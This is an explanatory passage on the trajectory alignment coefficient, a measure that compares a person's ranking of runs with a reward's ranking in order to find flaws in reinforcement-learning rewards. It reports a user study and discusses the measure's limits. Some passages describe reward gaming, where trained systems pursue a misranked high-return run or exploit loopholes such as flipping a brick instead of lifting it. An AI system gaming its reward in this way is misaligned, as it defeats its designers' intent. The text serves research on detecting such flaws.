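A single misranked pair shows that a reward has a flaw, but not how common such flaws are. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure called the trajectory alignment coefficient. A trajectory is the record of one run. A person ranks several trajectories, the designer ranks them again by their returns, and the coefficient compares the two rankings:

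σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The result runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The person can judge pairs separately instead of ranking everything, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) defines the measure in terms of such pairs.

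Suppose a safe drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time returns 4 on average, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The reward's ranking of these four options agrees with people's ranking on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

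Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient in runs that never end, if the trajectories in each pair start under the same conditions. A designer can therefore add this shaping to help an agent learn without affecting the test.

They tried the measure with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning. The participants saw a ranking of 12 runs in Hungry Thirsty, the game in which an agent must drink before it can eat. They then chose between pairs of rewards, most of which were written by the experts in Booth and colleagues' study or were rescaled versions of those. With only the reward values, participants picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than chance. With the coefficient, they picked it 93% of the time, and adding a plot of the two rankings raised this to 95%. The participants also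 found the choice less demanding with this help.

This fits the earlier evidence that people are bad at predicting behaviour from a reward. But the "expert" ranking came from the game's own measure of success, which the researchers also used to decide which reward was better. A real expert's ranking might contain mistakes or leave out part of the goal, which would make the coefficient less useful. The participants also chose between existing rewards rather than writing their own.

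A high coefficient can hide the kind of error that matters most for gaming. Suppose a reward ranks 12 runs in the same order as a person does, except that it puts the worst run first. Only 11 of the 66 pairs are wrong, so the coefficient is again 0.67. With 100 runs, the same error would leave it at 0.96. Training pushes a system toward the highest return, so the system might learn the misranked run. A designer should therefore check which runs score highest as well as how many pairs agree.

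### Runs that nobody thought to try

In Hungry Thirsty, an agent chooses among six actions at each of 200 steps, so more than 10¹⁵⁵ action sequences are possible. Muslimani and colleagues report that 12 runs gave much the same coefficients as a set of 1,200. But because the 12 came from the larger set, the agreement does not show that either set contained the behaviour a fully trained agent would find. The researchers warn that runs from one part of the task can miss problems elsewhere, and recommend including clearly different behaviours.

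A designer's mistaken beliefs can limit the tests as well as the reward. Popov and colleagues thought the robot arm could raise the brick only by holding it, so a list of test runs based on that belief would also have left out flipping the brick.

Learning systems can supply some of the missing runs. Muslimani and colleagues took theirs from agents partly trained on different rewards, and such agents may do things no person would think of. A stronger system may still find a loophole that these agents missed, and repairing a reward after watching one system can tailor it to that system. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox reports that 92% of 24 surveyed experts had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Knox also reports that a reward that works best with one learning set-up can do worse than other rewards with a different set-up.

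Designers can repeat the test as training produces new behaviour. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) calculates the coefficient on runs from agents' training. In a task where a simulated human must stand up, rewards learned by four existing methods scored between −0.01 and 0.35, and one learned by the paper's new method scored 0.63. The researchers could calculate the coefficient automatically because they knew the true reward. If only an expert can judge the runs, that expert has to keep ranking new ones as the system learns.
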